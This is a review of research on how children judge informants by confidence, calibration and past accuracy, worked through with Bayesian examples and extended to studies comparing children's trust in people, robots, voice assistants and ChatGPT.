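A listener can learn something from a speaker's confidence only if speakers show it more often when they are right than when they are wrong. People generally do, though far from perfectly. Winsor, Flowe and colleagues reanalyzed research on children's memory, including work on child witnesses, and found that from at least the age of eight, children's confidence provided considerable information about their accuracy.

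Bayes' rule, the formula behind the running count of accuracy, also shows how much difference confidence should make. Let R mean that an answer is right, W that it is wrong and C that the speaker sounds confident. P(C | R) is the probability that the speaker sounds confident if the answer is right. The rule gives:

P(R | C) = P(C | R) × P(R) / P(C)

P(W | C) = P(C | W) × P(W) / P(C)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(C):

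P(R | C) / P(W | C) = [P(R) / P(W)] × [P(C | R) / P(C | W)]

The left side is the odds that the answer is right once the listener has heard how confident the speaker is. The first fraction on the right is the odds before that. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how often right answers are given confidently, divided by how often wrong answers are.

As an invented example, suppose a girl asks her grandfather about birds, and he is right 80% of the time. The odds that any one answer is right are 4 to 1. He sounds confident on 90% of his right answers and 30% of his wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3, or 3. When he sounds confident, the odds rise to 12 to 1, and the probability that he is right rises from 0.80 to 12/13, or about 0.92. The same figures for 100 of his answers look like this:

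| How the grandfather sounds | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| Hesitant | 8 | 14 | 36% |

The speaker's hesitation is more informative than his confidence. He hesitates on 10% of his right answers and 70% of his wrong ones, a ratio of 1 to 7, so when he hesitates, the girl goes from 80% sure that he is right to 36% sure. If she believes him only when he sounds confident, she accepts 90% of his right answers and 30% of his wrong ones. The difference, 60 points, is her discrimination score.

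If he also sounded confident on 90% of his wrong answers, the ratio would be 1 and she couldn't use his confidence to judge whether an answer was right. The same is true of someone who hedges everything, or of a machine that gives every answer in the same confident voice. So a listener needs to know how closely a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. Psychologists call this the speaker's calibration, which is different from the calibration of a child's trust in the speaker.

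Adults seem to consider calibration, meaning how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they learn otherwise. In their two experiments, participants chose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. Their choices depended on which witness had shown good calibration, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone could explain them.

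### When the confident speaker has been wrong

*You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* tested whom preschoolers believe when confidence and past accuracy conflict. The 96 four- and five-year-olds watched two women give different facts about unfamiliar animals, such as a lanternfish, one confidently and one hesitantly. Half of the children knew nothing else about the women and sided with the confident one 59% of the time. The other half had first heard the confident woman get four easy facts wrong, such as where whales live (she said in the ground), while the hesitant woman got them right. These children sided with the confident woman 41% of the time.

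In the second group, the younger half (up to about five years and one month) sided with the confident but inaccurate woman 49% of the time, and the older half did so 32% of the time. The pattern remained among children who correctly recalled which woman had been right, so poor memory does not explain it. None of these preferences was overwhelming. Children also favored one of the two sets of answers for no obvious reason, and this preference had a somewhat larger effect than whether they had seen the women's records.

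The likelihood ratio helps explain why the younger children may have been torn. Under the running count of accuracy with an open-minded prior, the odds that a woman's next answer is right are 5 to 1 after four right answers and 1 to 5 after four wrong ones. Suppose a child gives the women's hesitation and confidence the same weight as the invented grandfather's. Hesitation then lowers the accurate woman's odds to 5/7, and confidence raises the inaccurate woman's to 3/5. If exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the accurate woman are 5/7 divided by 3/5, or 25/21. That is a probability of about 54%, compared with 96% if the women's manner did not differ.

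The younger children sided with the accurate woman 51% of the time. The grandfather's figures are invented, so the close match is mostly luck, but the calculation shows that a child could weigh both cues and still end up close to chance. Such a child has overlooked that the confident woman was wrong all four times, so her confidence should no longer count in her favor. The older children may have begun to realize this. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* suggests two other explanations. Younger children may not know which cue is more reliable, or they may know but find a confident manner hard to ignore.

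### Whose confidence to believe

In the lanternfish experiment, one woman was always confident and the other always hesitant, so children did not need to notice whether either woman's confidence changed with her accuracy. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011) gave five- and six-year-olds and adults a task in which they did need to notice this. Birch, Severson and Baimel, who describe the task in their later study of calibration, report that two witnesses said they knew it had been sunny when somebody hit a ball through a window. Each witness also said she knew who had done it, but they named different people. One said she knew the ball was red, while the other thought maybe it was blue.

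At first, both children and adults tended to believe the witness who was confident about everything. They then learned that both witnesses had been right about the weather and wrong about the ball. Adults now preferred the witness who had been unsure about the ball, because her confidence had matched her accuracy, but children continued to believe the one who had been confidently wrong. A follow-up in which informants taught new words gave the same result for children. Adults who had to do a second task at the same time also kept preferring the more confident informant, so children may have difficulty partly because they have so much information to keep track of.

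In *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020) made the task easier. Their first experiment tested 502 children aged 3 to 12. Two women said what they thought was in each of four covered boxes, one always confidently and the other always hesitantly. Some children saw both women look inside first, so the confident woman had good reason to be sure. Others saw that neither woman had looked, and then heard that both were wrong. In a pilot without that last step, some children excused the confident woman by saying she must have peeked.

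Both women then spoke confidently about new animals, and children chose whom to ask and whose names to accept.

| Age | Chose the previously confident woman when both had looked | Chose her when neither had looked |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 53% | 51% |
| 5–6 | 57% | 48% |
| 7 and older | 55% | 51% |

Children aged five and older took some account of whether the woman's confidence was justified, but the effect on whom they learned from was small. The effect was clearer when the experimenter asked who was smarter. About 72% of children chose the confident woman when both women had looked, and about 54% chose her when neither had.

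In the second experiment, both women were confident, but only one had looked in the boxes. The 84 children, aged four to eight, preferred to learn about new animals from the woman who had looked. They chose her 58% of the time, and 73% of them said she was smarter. In the third experiment, both women were hesitant. The woman who had not looked was now better calibrated, because she had good reason to be unsure. The 76 children, aged five to eight, showed no preference for her. Birch and colleagues conclude that children recognize unjustified confidence by about age four but do not recognize justified hesitation until after age eight.

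Another possible explanation for this difference is that children may prefer a woman who has looked in the boxes, because she seems to know more. That preference and an understanding of calibration would favor the same woman in the second experiment but different women in the third, where they could cancel out. The two experiments might therefore give different results even if children understood hesitation as well as confidence. Birch and colleagues also urge caution about the third experiment, but for a different reason: a woman who has looked may hesitate because what she saw was unclear.

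Gelpí and colleagues tested whether people trust an informant less after a confident mistake than after a wrong guess. A woman recommended one of two blocks for starting a machine, either confidently or as a guess. Her block failed on all six tries, while the other worked every time. She then returned with two new blocks and said she knew which was better. Adults were less likely to follow her if she had been confident the first time than if she had said she was guessing. Three-year-olds followed her about 80% of the time, with no clear difference between the two conditions. In a version with two informants, 49 four-year-olds heard one woman confidently recommend the wrong block and another recommend the same block as a guess. When the women later disagreed and both sounded sure, the children were about equally likely to follow either of them.

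To interpret these choices, Gelpí and colleagues built a Bayesian model in which an informant may or may not have self-knowledge, the ability to tell what she knows from what she does not. If she has it, her stated confidence matches what she knows except in a small share of cases, δ. If she lacks it, she claims to know half the time, whether or not she does. The likelihood ratio for "I know" is therefore (1 − δ) / δ with self-knowledge and 1 without it. With the δ of 0.01 that best fits adults' choices, an informant with self-knowledge is 99 times as likely to say "I know" when she knows as when she does not. A confident mistake suggests that an informant lacks self-knowledge, which makes her next "I know" much less convincing.

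The full model fitted adults best. For three- and four-year-olds, a simpler model that tracked accuracy but not self-knowledge fitted better, though the evidence at age four is thin. On data from an earlier experiment with four-year-olds, the simpler model only just reached the usual threshold for positive evidence over the full model. On data from the version with two informants, the best-fitting model tracked neither general knowledge nor self-knowledge.

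Studies disagree about when children begin to use calibration, probably in part because some tasks require children to remember more than others. Tenney and colleagues showed children a single confident mistake and revealed only afterward that it was wrong, so children had to remember how each witness had sounded. Birch and colleagues gave four examples in a row, and children could tell at the time whether each woman had reason to be sure. Everyday life is usually closer to Tenney's harder task, because people make mistakes days apart and listeners often find out late or not at all.

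### Credit for admitting ignorance

Preschoolers prefer an informant who knows an answer to one who admits to not knowing, as Koenig and Harris found with the names of familiar objects. But in experiments by Kushnir and Koenig (2017), which Gelpí and colleagues summarize, four-year-olds were willing to accept later claims from someone who had admitted to not knowing, though not from someone who had been confidently wrong. This may not show that children understand calibration, because a person who says "I don't know" has not given a wrong answer.

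Children find it harder to appreciate an admission of ignorance when it is the best possible answer. Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2016) asked children aged 5 to 10 to choose the better expert from two informants. Some questions had answers a person could find out, such as how many windows the White House has, while others did not, such as how many leaves are on all the trees in the world. One informant always gave an exact figure, such as 809,343,573,353,235 for the leaves, and the other always said that nobody could answer the question precisely.

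Only children older than nine chose the informant who admitted ignorance about the leaves. Younger children recognized that this kind of information would be harder to get, but they still thought the person who gave an exact figure was the better expert. Birch and colleagues doubt that even the older children were giving credit for honesty, since those children could have been avoiding someone who made an impossible claim.

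An exact figure may appeal to young children because it seems to show knowledge. In the second study in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, 159 children aged 4 to 10 heard pairs of characters describe invented things. One character might say that dibleurs are birds, and the other that they are birds with a very long yellow beak. Children tended to think the character who gave more information knew more, although they had no evidence that either was right. By about age five, they did so even when the two descriptions contradicted each other. This inference is often reasonable, since people usually have more to say about things they know well. But a more detailed claim can be wrong in more ways, and an honest "nobody knows" gives no detail about the thing itself.

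Children start to value modesty in general somewhat earlier than the leaf-counting results suggest. Gelpí and colleagues cite studies in which children aged seven and older tended to see people who avoided unwarranted certainty as nicer, more knowledgeable and better to learn from than arrogant people. Younger children showed no consistent preference.

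## Do children track accuracy in robots and scripted voice assistants?

Young children use a machine's record of accuracy. Preschoolers are generally willing to accept a robot's or voice assistant's names for new things after hearing it name familiar things correctly, and less willing after hearing it make obvious mistakes. Mistakes seem to reduce the youngest children's trust in a machine more than their trust in a person. These experiments are the closest test of whether the research on people carries over, because researchers can give a person and a machine the same record. They did this by scripting the machines' answers, including the mistakes.

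### Two machines with different records

Early experiments replaced the two people in the conflicting-informants task with two machines. Danovitch and Alzahabi used computers in 2013, and *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that three- to five-year-olds tended to trust a previously accurate computer over an inaccurate one when asked about unfamiliar things.

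Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman did something similar with Nao, a small humanoid robot used in many of these studies. *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes how 60 three-year-olds watched videos of a woman sitting between a purple Nao and an orange one. She asked the robots to name familiar objects, including a hairbrush and a teddy bear. One robot got every name right and the other got them all wrong. When the robots later gave different names, such as "gobi" and "danu", for unfamiliar objects, the children preferred to learn from the robot that had been right. They could therefore use past accuracy to choose between two robots, at an age when children sometimes fail to do so with two people.

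### The same record for a person and a machine

A choice between two robots doesn't show how children would treat a person who made the same mistakes. *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant* (Li and Yow, 2024) compared a robot with a person, using 120 children aged three to five in Singapore in 2017 and 2018. Each child met only one informant, either a Nao robot or a woman, who named familiar objects accurately or inaccurately. The informant then named new objects, and the child could accept or reject each name.

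Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* describes two precautions. The woman matched her movements to the robot's. A separate experimenter sat beside the child and asked the questions, so that the child would not feel pressured to agree with the informant.

Children of all ages trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman. Children below the median age of about four years and seven months trusted the inaccurate robot less than the inaccurate woman, while older children distrusted both to a similar degree. The age finding is less secure than the rest because splitting 120 children by age, informant and accuracy leaves only about 15 in each group. An earlier conference abstract, Li and Yow's *Do children really have a trust bias?*, reported lower trust in the inaccurate robot across the whole sample.

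Zuofei Geng, Bei Zeng and Jin Huang added voice assistants to the comparison in *Living in a digital ecology* (November 2025). They randomly assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers to six groups of about 30. Each child's informant was a voice assistant, a robot or a human, and was either accurate or inaccurate. The children were just over four years old on average, and most were probably aged from three and a half to four years and eight months. They answered questions about how far their informant could act and think for itself, then did a word-learning task like Li and Yow's.

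The children considered past accuracy when deciding whether to trust voice assistants and robots, but they generally kept trusting a human who had been inaccurate. Their beliefs about what the informant could do for itself explained some of the variation in how much they trusted voice assistants and humans.

None of these children had a second informant, so their persistent trust in the human fits the earlier research on lone informants. They did not show the same trust in the machines, so the bias to trust testimony that Jaswal and colleagues described may be mostly a bias to trust people.

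Li and Yow's findings agree with this. Roughly four out of five of the children Geng and colleagues tested would have been in Li and Yow's younger group, which was more forgiving of the woman. Still, with about 30 children in each group, a small loss of trust in the inaccurate human could have gone unnoticed. It is safer to conclude that children lost more trust in the machines after errors than to conclude that they lost none in the humans.

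Children may lose trust in machines faster than in people because they have less experience with machines. Suppose a child keeps a running count of accuracy and expects a new person and a new machine each to be right 90% of the time, but has ten times as much experience with people. The child's prior could be Beta(18,2) for the person and Beta(1.8,0.2) for the machine.

| Informant | Expected accuracy at the start | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
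|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90% | 92% | 75% |
| Machine | 90% | 97% | 30% |

These priors are invented, but they produce the same pattern as the experiments. The child trusts accurate people and accurate machines almost equally, but loses far more trust in a machine that makes mistakes than in a person who does. If this explanation is right, the difference should shrink as children gain experience with machines. A child who has heard hundreds of right answers from a smart speaker should be about as forgiving of its errors as of a teacher's.

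There is little evidence either way. Asia Research News suggests that children may come to see robots as reliable sources as they spend more time with smart machines. But Li and colleagues cite research in which owning a voice assistant made no difference to which informants children preferred. That research concerns only preferences, so experience could still affect how children react to errors.

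Politeness could also make children reluctant to reject a human informant's answers, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Li and Yow had a separate experimenter ask the questions, and the younger children still trusted the inaccurate woman more than the inaccurate robot.

### A person against a machine

In *People Do Not Always Know Best*, Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed Canadian three- and five-year-olds a video of a young woman and a Nao robot sitting side by side. The robot named familiar objects correctly, while the woman made mistakes such as calling a car a book and a cup a dog. The children then had to choose between the different made-up names the two gave to unfamiliar things, such as the top of a turkey baster and a silicone muffin container (*Preschoolers prefer to learn from a competent robot than an incompetent human*, 2023). Three-year-olds accepted the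 robot's names and the woman's equally often, but five-year-olds learned significantly more from the robot.

The robot was the accurate informant for every child in this study, so five-year-olds who preferred robots regardless of accuracy would have made the same choices. The result for three-year-olds is also ambiguous, because they may have ignored accuracy or been torn between an accurate robot and a more familiar kind of informant.

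In *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, Stower, Kappas and Sommer used a design that can separate the effect of accuracy on children's trust from the effect of liking robots. They showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a human and a robot. For some children both informants were reliable, for others only the human was, and for the rest only the robot was. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports that children preferred whichever informant was reliable, both when choosing whom to ask and when choosing whose answer to accept. When both were reliable, children leaned toward the robot.

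Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a voice assistant. They tested 90 children in China, 30 at each age from three to five, along with 30 adults. The informants, shown on video, were a Xiaomi smart speaker and a woman. The experimenter told each child in advance which informant would give right answers and which would give wrong ones. Each informant then named three familiar things, and the inaccurate one got all three wrong, for example by calling pants "shoes".

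The children then faced four questions they could not answer themselves. Some children had to name invented objects, while others had to say how people behave at the festival of an invented ethnic group, including what special clothes they wear. They said whom they wanted to ask and, after hearing both answers, whom they trusted, and then gave their own final answer. On all three measures, children and adults favored the accurate informant, whether it was the speaker or the woman. Three-year-olds favored the accurate informant less strongly than older children did when saying whom they trusted, but age made no clear difference to the final answers.

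The effect on final answers was very large (d = 2.76). This figure compares people who had seen the speaker be right with people who had seen it be wrong, so it should be about twice as large as one that measures distance from chance. Half of it is 1.38, still well above the median of 0.96 for four-year-olds choosing between people's answers in the 2019 review *Children's Selective Trust*. The adults in the sample and the experimenter's warning may each have raised the effect. Because of the warning, the experiment can't show how much the children worked out from the errors themselves, but it suggests that preschoolers will act on a plain statement that a voice assistant is going to be wrong.

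The kind of question made no reliable difference either. After a speaker named pants wrongly, children also trusted it less about what to wear to a festival. With people, children often consider whether an informant is good at the subject they are asking about. But these children had heard that the speaker would always be wrong, so they had little reason to consider this.

### Why the results differ

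The five comparisons between people and machines agree better about older preschoolers than about younger ones.

| Study | What the child judged | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yow, ages 3–5 | One robot or one human | Trusted the inaccurate human more than the inaccurate robot | Distrusted both when inaccurate |
| *Living in a digital ecology*, mostly ages 3–4 | One voice assistant, robot or human | Used accuracy for machines, generally trusted humans | Not a separate group |
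| Baumann and colleagues, ages 3 and 5 | Accurate robot against inaccurate human | No preference | Preferred the robot |
| Stower and colleagues, ages 3–6 | Robot against human, in three pairings | Leaned more toward the robot | Leaned more toward the human |
| Li and colleagues, ages 3–5 | Voice assistant against human | Preferred the accurate informant, less strongly on one measure | Preferred the accurate informant |

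A study Wei Deng presented at a child development conference also supports the view that the youngest children favor people. Three- to six-year-olds chose between a robot and a human. According to the session program, SRCD's *Children's social and cognitive interactions with robots*, three-year-olds always trusted the human too much, while older children preferred whichever informant was more reliable.

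The study by Stower and colleagues is the exception, since its younger children leaned toward the robot. The online format, with parents guiding the children, could have produced this, or the children may have found choosing the robot more fun. Dolan notes that the novelty of robots could have biased the answers. The study had only about 37 children in each pairing, which is few for measuring how preferences change between the ages of three and six.

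Part of the disagreement may come from treating two kinds of favoritism as one. A child can trust people more from the start or be more forgiving of their mistakes. Li and Yow found that children were more forgiving of a person's mistakes than a robot's, but found no difference in trust when both were accurate. Children in the study by Stower and colleagues often preferred the robot as a friend and as someone to share a secret with, but a child could have those preferences and still be more forgiving of a woman's errors. There is better evidence for this greater forgiveness than for a general preference for people, though the forgiveness seems to fade between the ages of four and five.

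Children may also see the same error differently depending on who makes it. In the study by Stower and colleagues, children tended to say that an unreliable human was doing things on purpose, but not that an unreliable robot was. An adult who calls a ball a shoe on purpose presumably knows the right word and may be playing a game. A robot that makes the same mistake by accident may lack the right word, which is a better reason to doubt its next answer.

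The results for two accurate informants are easier to reconcile. Li and Yow found that children trusted the robot and the woman equally, while Stower and colleagues found a preference for the robot. Each child in Li and Yow's study met only one informant, either the robot or the woman, and could accept everything it said. In the study by Stower and colleagues, children had to choose between two informants who had both been right, so even a slight liking for robots could determine their choice. That preference doesn't mean children would believe a robot more than a person if they heard only one of them.

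### Bodies, faces and voices

The main evidence that a machine needs humanlike features comes from Brink and Wellman's second experiment. They showed a new group of 47 three-year-olds two faceless machines. The machines had the same robotic voice as the Nao robots, but they did not interact with the woman and talked only when a hand pulled a string. The children recognized which machine had been accurate, but they did not consistently trust it when the two machines named new objects.

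In the first experiment, children who believed the robots could think and make decisions were more likely to favor the accurate one. Brink and Wellman concluded that children this young learn from a machine as they do from a person only if the machine seems to have a mind of its own.

Later results make a humanlike body look less important. Baumann and colleagues repeated their experiment with Cozmo, a small robot shaped like a truck, and children of both ages responded much as they had to Nao. In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), the informants did not speak. Five-year-olds still followed accurate robots that gave little sign of acting for themselves, though three-year-olds hesitated to follow a competent robot over an incompetent human. The voice assistants in the two Chinese studies had no humanlike body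 either, and children as young as three took their accuracy into account.

Whether a machine converses may matter more than what it looks like. The sea-urchin machines had no faces, but they also took no part in the exchange with the woman and talked only when somebody pulled a string, whereas a voice assistant replies when someone speaks to it. Brink and Wellman changed all of these features at once, so their result cannot show which one mattered. They also tested only 47 children, so a weak preference for the accurate machine would have been hard to detect.

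Humanlike features do seem to affect other kinds of trust. Li, Mao and colleagues found in *Appearance, Behaviour, and Emotion* that children aged four to six put more trust in robots that were more humanlike, in a game where they could give away gold coins in the hope of getting some back. The robots in that game had no record of right and wrong answers, so the result doesn't show whether a face makes children better at using such a record.

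### Losing trust and regaining it

Two research teams followed children's trust as an informant's record of accuracy changed. In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) had 94 Italian children aged three, five, seven and nine play a guessing game twice, once with a Nao robot and once with a person. The child and the partner sat at the same table. An experimenter hid a doll under one of two boxes, the partner guessed where it was, and then the child guessed.

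The partner guessed correctly until the child had copied three guesses in a row. It then guessed wrongly until the child had gone against three in a row, and then guessed correctly again. If the child never did this, the phase ended after ten rounds. The researchers turned the number of rounds into a score from 0 to 8, with higher scores for children who were quicker to trust or slower to stop trusting.

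Overall, children treated the robot and the person alike. Trust was harder to restore than to build, with scores averaging 1.19 points lower in the last phase than in the first. Three-year-olds were the most trusting. Di Dio and colleagues report that, after they accounted for whether children understood false beliefs, three-year-olds trusted the person more than the robot, by 1.04 points, and seven-year-olds trusted the robot more, by 1.33 points. The evidence for the three-year-olds' preference is weak because the difference is only about one and a half times its standard error of 0.67.

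The game also differs from ordinary testimony because the partner could not see where the doll was and so had no knowledge to pass on. Children who understood false beliefs tended to trust both partners less, perhaps because they realized this. And with only two boxes, a partner who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, since the child can choose the other box. Some children who seemed to have lost trust may just have worked this out.

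In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged four to seven play an online game with either a Nao robot or a woman on video. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three made-up names for an unfamiliar object. The child picked a name and found out whether the partner had been right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After an error, some partners said they had made a mistake, some also apologized, and others gloated that they had told the child the wrong name.

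Children's trust in both the robot and the woman rose clearly after two right answers and fell sharply after two wrong ones. The running count of right and wrong answers, starting from a uniform Beta(1,1) prior, predicts a much slower fall.

| Partner's record so far | Expected accuracy of the next answer | Children who chose the partner's name |
|---|---|---|
| Four right, one wrong | 71% | 57–68% |
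| Four right, two wrong | 63% | 25–43%, but 7% for the gloating woman |
| Four right, three wrong | 56% | 18–25%, but 11% for the gloating woman |

A child who picked at random would choose the partner's name 33% of the time. Under the running count, the partner's name would still be the best choice after three errors, with a 56% chance of being right, compared with 22% for each of the others. But most children had stopped choosing it by then. They apparently gave recent answers more weight than old ones, so the robot's good record did not keep their trust for long, at least when it consisted of only four answers.

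Children lost trust fastest in partners who gloated. This is a problem for the idea that children forgive people because they think people's errors are deliberate. Forgiveness may depend on whether the child sees a deliberate error as a game or as a trick.

Older children were generally less trusting than younger ones, especially of a robot that merely admitted a mistake. Surprisingly, though, they trusted a robot that apologized more than a woman who apologized. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children may hear a person's apology as good manners and a robot's as sincere, perhaps even as a promise to do better. The robot apologized after every error but kept giving wrong answers, so its apologies were no evidence that it would improve. These comparisons come from exploratory analyses with 28 children in each group, so other researchers would need to replicate them before anyone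 could rely on the details.

### Errors that were hard to miss

Children trust scripted machines more when the machines have been accurate, as they do with people. Researchers have shown this mainly with short, completely one-sided records. In the naming experiments, each informant was always right or always wrong, sometimes about as few as three objects. None of these studies included a comparison like Pasquini and colleagues', in which four-year-olds compared a woman who got three names right with one who got one right. Nor did any of the machines make the small errors that four-year-olds failed to notice in Baer and colleagues' shape-copying contests.

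As a result, the experiments provide little evidence about calibration. A child who distrusts a speaker that is always wrong might completely trust one that is right 80% of the time, or hardly trust it at all. The experiments also don't measure discrimination, because no child had to tell right answers from wrong ones when a machine kept giving both.

Most of the tests involved names for unfamiliar objects. The festival questions were closer to general knowledge, but Li and colleagues had invented the customs, so the children couldn't check the answers against anything they already knew.

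The experiments also made the errors clear to children. In the naming experiments, the machines misnamed things that preschoolers already knew, such as pants and teddy bears. The two games with changing records used questions that children could not answer, but the children learned the right answer after each round. In the word game, a wrong choice set off a buzzer and put a red cross on the screen, and the experimenter then told the child whether the partner had been right.

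## Whom do children ask when the machine has no record?

From about age seven, children often choose to ask a machine for facts about the world and a person about someone's private life. Younger children's preferences vary between studies. Most of this research measures whom children want to ask, but children who ask a machine do not always believe its answer.

A child with no record of a source's accuracy has only a prior expectation of it, which can differ by topic. Suppose a boy expects a chatbot to be right about planets 90% of the time and his father 70% of the time. For a question about the boy's own first word, he expects the chatbot to be right 5% of the time and his father 95% of the time. He will sensibly ask the chatbot about planets and his father about the word. But he would make the same choices if he expected the chatbot to be right about planets 71% of the time, or always,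 so his choices do not show whether he trusts it the right amount.

### A parent or ChatGPT

The most direct test with a spoken language model comes from Uppsala University in Sweden, where Kim Astor, Katja Kallin, Adam Ström and Gustaf Gredebäck tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. They published the study in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026, and SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail. For each question, the child could ask either their mother or father, who was on the phone in a nearby room, or ChatGPT, which spoke through an iPad. Only the chosen source would answer.

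The study used seven factual, seven personal and seven social questions. Factual questions had stable answers, such as the distance to the moon. Personal questions were about the child's own life, such as what their first word was. Social questions were about making sense of other people, such as what it means when somebody keeps looking at you but says nothing. The researchers muted the microphones between turns, so children could choose ChatGPT without their parents knowing.

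Scores ran from −7, for a child who always chose the parent, to 7, for a child who always chose ChatGPT. The shares in brackets are converted from these scores on the assumption that each question counted for one point either way, as the ends of the scale imply.

| Average score (share of questions put to ChatGPT) | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 2.23 (66%) | 2.09 (65%) |
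| Social | 2.74 (70%) | 2.83 (70%) |
| Personal | −2.60 (31%) | −4.26 (20%) |

These children had known their parents all their lives and ChatGPT for a few minutes. Corriveau and Harris suggested that children build up deep trust in familiar people, but these children still passed over a parent on most questions about the wider world. One child told the researchers, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." Years of being right about everyday matters, such as where the shoes are, may not count for much when a child has a question about the moon.

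Astor and colleagues predicted that children would ask the AI about facts and their parents about personal matters. They made no prediction about social questions, because children might think that only a person can explain feelings, or that these questions have right answers, as factual questions do. The children chose ChatGPT for social questions about as often as for factual ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

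This doesn't necessarily mean that children think ChatGPT understands people. The researchers had told ChatGPT the children's names and interests, and the children had just chatted with it for about five minutes and then watched a demonstration of what it could do. They could talk to their parents any day. If the novelty led them to pick ChatGPT about two-thirds of the time, except when it obviously couldn't know the answer, the scores would look much the same. Astor and colleagues list both the novelty and the extra time with the AI as limitations, and they did not ask children to explain their choices. A safer conclusion is that children did not treat questions about other people as something only a parent could answer.

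The other limits matter more for how widely the result applies. The researchers used one AI system and a fairly homogeneous group of children from one university city. They tested the two age groups in separate waves during 2025, so a difference between six- and eight-year-olds could have causes other than age.

When the researchers asked whether ChatGPT could make mistakes, most of the children (82%) said yes. The figure was 94% among eight-year-olds, which implies roughly 70% among six-year-olds. One six-year-old said, "Everyone can make mistakes." Another answered, "Yes, he just lied," as if the AI had meant to be wrong.

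Even so, 51% of the children said the AI knew the most about things, while 23% named their parents and 26% said both knew the same amount. Only one eight-year-old named a parent, so about 15 of the six-year-olds must have. Older children trusted the AI more relative to their parents but were also more aware that it could be wrong, which Astor and colleagues call a "developmental paradox".

The paradox is smaller than it seems. Trust increased in what children said about who knows the most, but not in whom they asked, since eight-year-olds turned to ChatGPT for facts no more often than six-year-olds did. The two beliefs are also compatible. The boy in the invented example thinks the chatbot is wrong about planets one time in ten, but he still asks it because he thinks his father is wrong three times in ten.

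Knowing that a source makes mistakes should affect whether a child believes its answers. The Swedish study measured only which source children chose, not whether they would believe a false answer. A child who asked ChatGPT how far away the moon is may have accepted the answer without question or not believed it at all.

### Why the topic matters

As children get older, they distinguish more sharply between questions for machines and questions for people. In *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) compared a human informant with an unfamiliar voice assistant. In their first study, 40 children aged four and five and 40 aged seven and eight heard both informants answer questions. In their second, another 80 children of the same ages chose which informant to ask. In both studies, the older children favored the assistant for facts and the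 human for personal information more strongly than the younger children did. The personal questions were about the experimenter, introduced as the human informant's friend, so the human had an obvious advantage in answering them.

Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026) write in *Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants* that the four- and five-year-olds favored the human for facts. The finding that preference for the assistant grew with age is more secure, but it would also hold if the youngest children had favored the assistant, only slightly less than the older children did.

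Younger children may not know what a machine could have found out. *Is the Device Always Right?* (Girouard, 2021), a conference summary of research with the same two age groups, reports that the younger children trusted a new voice assistant to give personal information about the researcher. They also thought of it as more humanlike than the older children did. The older children trusted it for information about science and culture. In Sweden, too, the clearest difference between the age groups was that eight-year-olds took more of the personal questions to their parents.

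An obvious explanation is that children ask the source they think is more likely to know the answer. *The Minds That Matter* (2025) supports this. Children chose between a robot that could think and one that could feel, and the odds that they chose the thinking robot were about 2.5 times as high for factual questions as for social ones. For factual questions, those odds rose by 48% with each year of age. At that rate, if half of the children at one age chose the thinking robot, about 60% would a year later and 69% the year after that. For social questions, age made no clear difference.

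But Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch found no link between children's preferences and what they said each informant was capable of knowing, though with 80 children in each study, they could have missed a modest one. Children may also learn which questions people usually ask machines. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 18 families who received a smart speaker. In that study, 24% of the questions from five- and six-year-olds were about science and technology, and only 9% were about personal information. Habit can't be the whole explanation either, because having a voice assistant at home made no difference to the preferences that Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch measured.

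Children's choice also depends on whether an event has happened yet. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2025), in *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions*, asked 164 children aged seven to ten to judge how well Google and a person could answer questions about past, present and future events, and to choose which would give the better answer. Their earlier study, *Children's Judgments About Asking for Past, Present, and Future Information* (2022), involved 80 children in the same age range. Goldstein and colleagues report that children of all these ages in the earlier study favored Google for past events, and that their preference for Google on present and future events grew with age.

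*Children's beliefs about search engines* (Girouard-Hallam, 2024) reports a similar pattern when the alternative was a teacher. With age, children endorsed Google more and the teacher less for events happening today, while their choices about yesterday's events stayed the same. The shift for today's events makes sense because a search engine can find news that a teacher in a classroom may not have seen.

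Questions about the future are different because nobody has the answer yet. Lauren Girouard (who published the earlier studies as Girouard-Hallam) and Susan Gelman summarize their research in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026). They report that by age seven, children often prefer technology to peers, teachers and other adults for science facts, current events and predictions about the future. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since machines can provide good weather forecasts. But a child who would ask a machine about any future event overestimates what it can predict.

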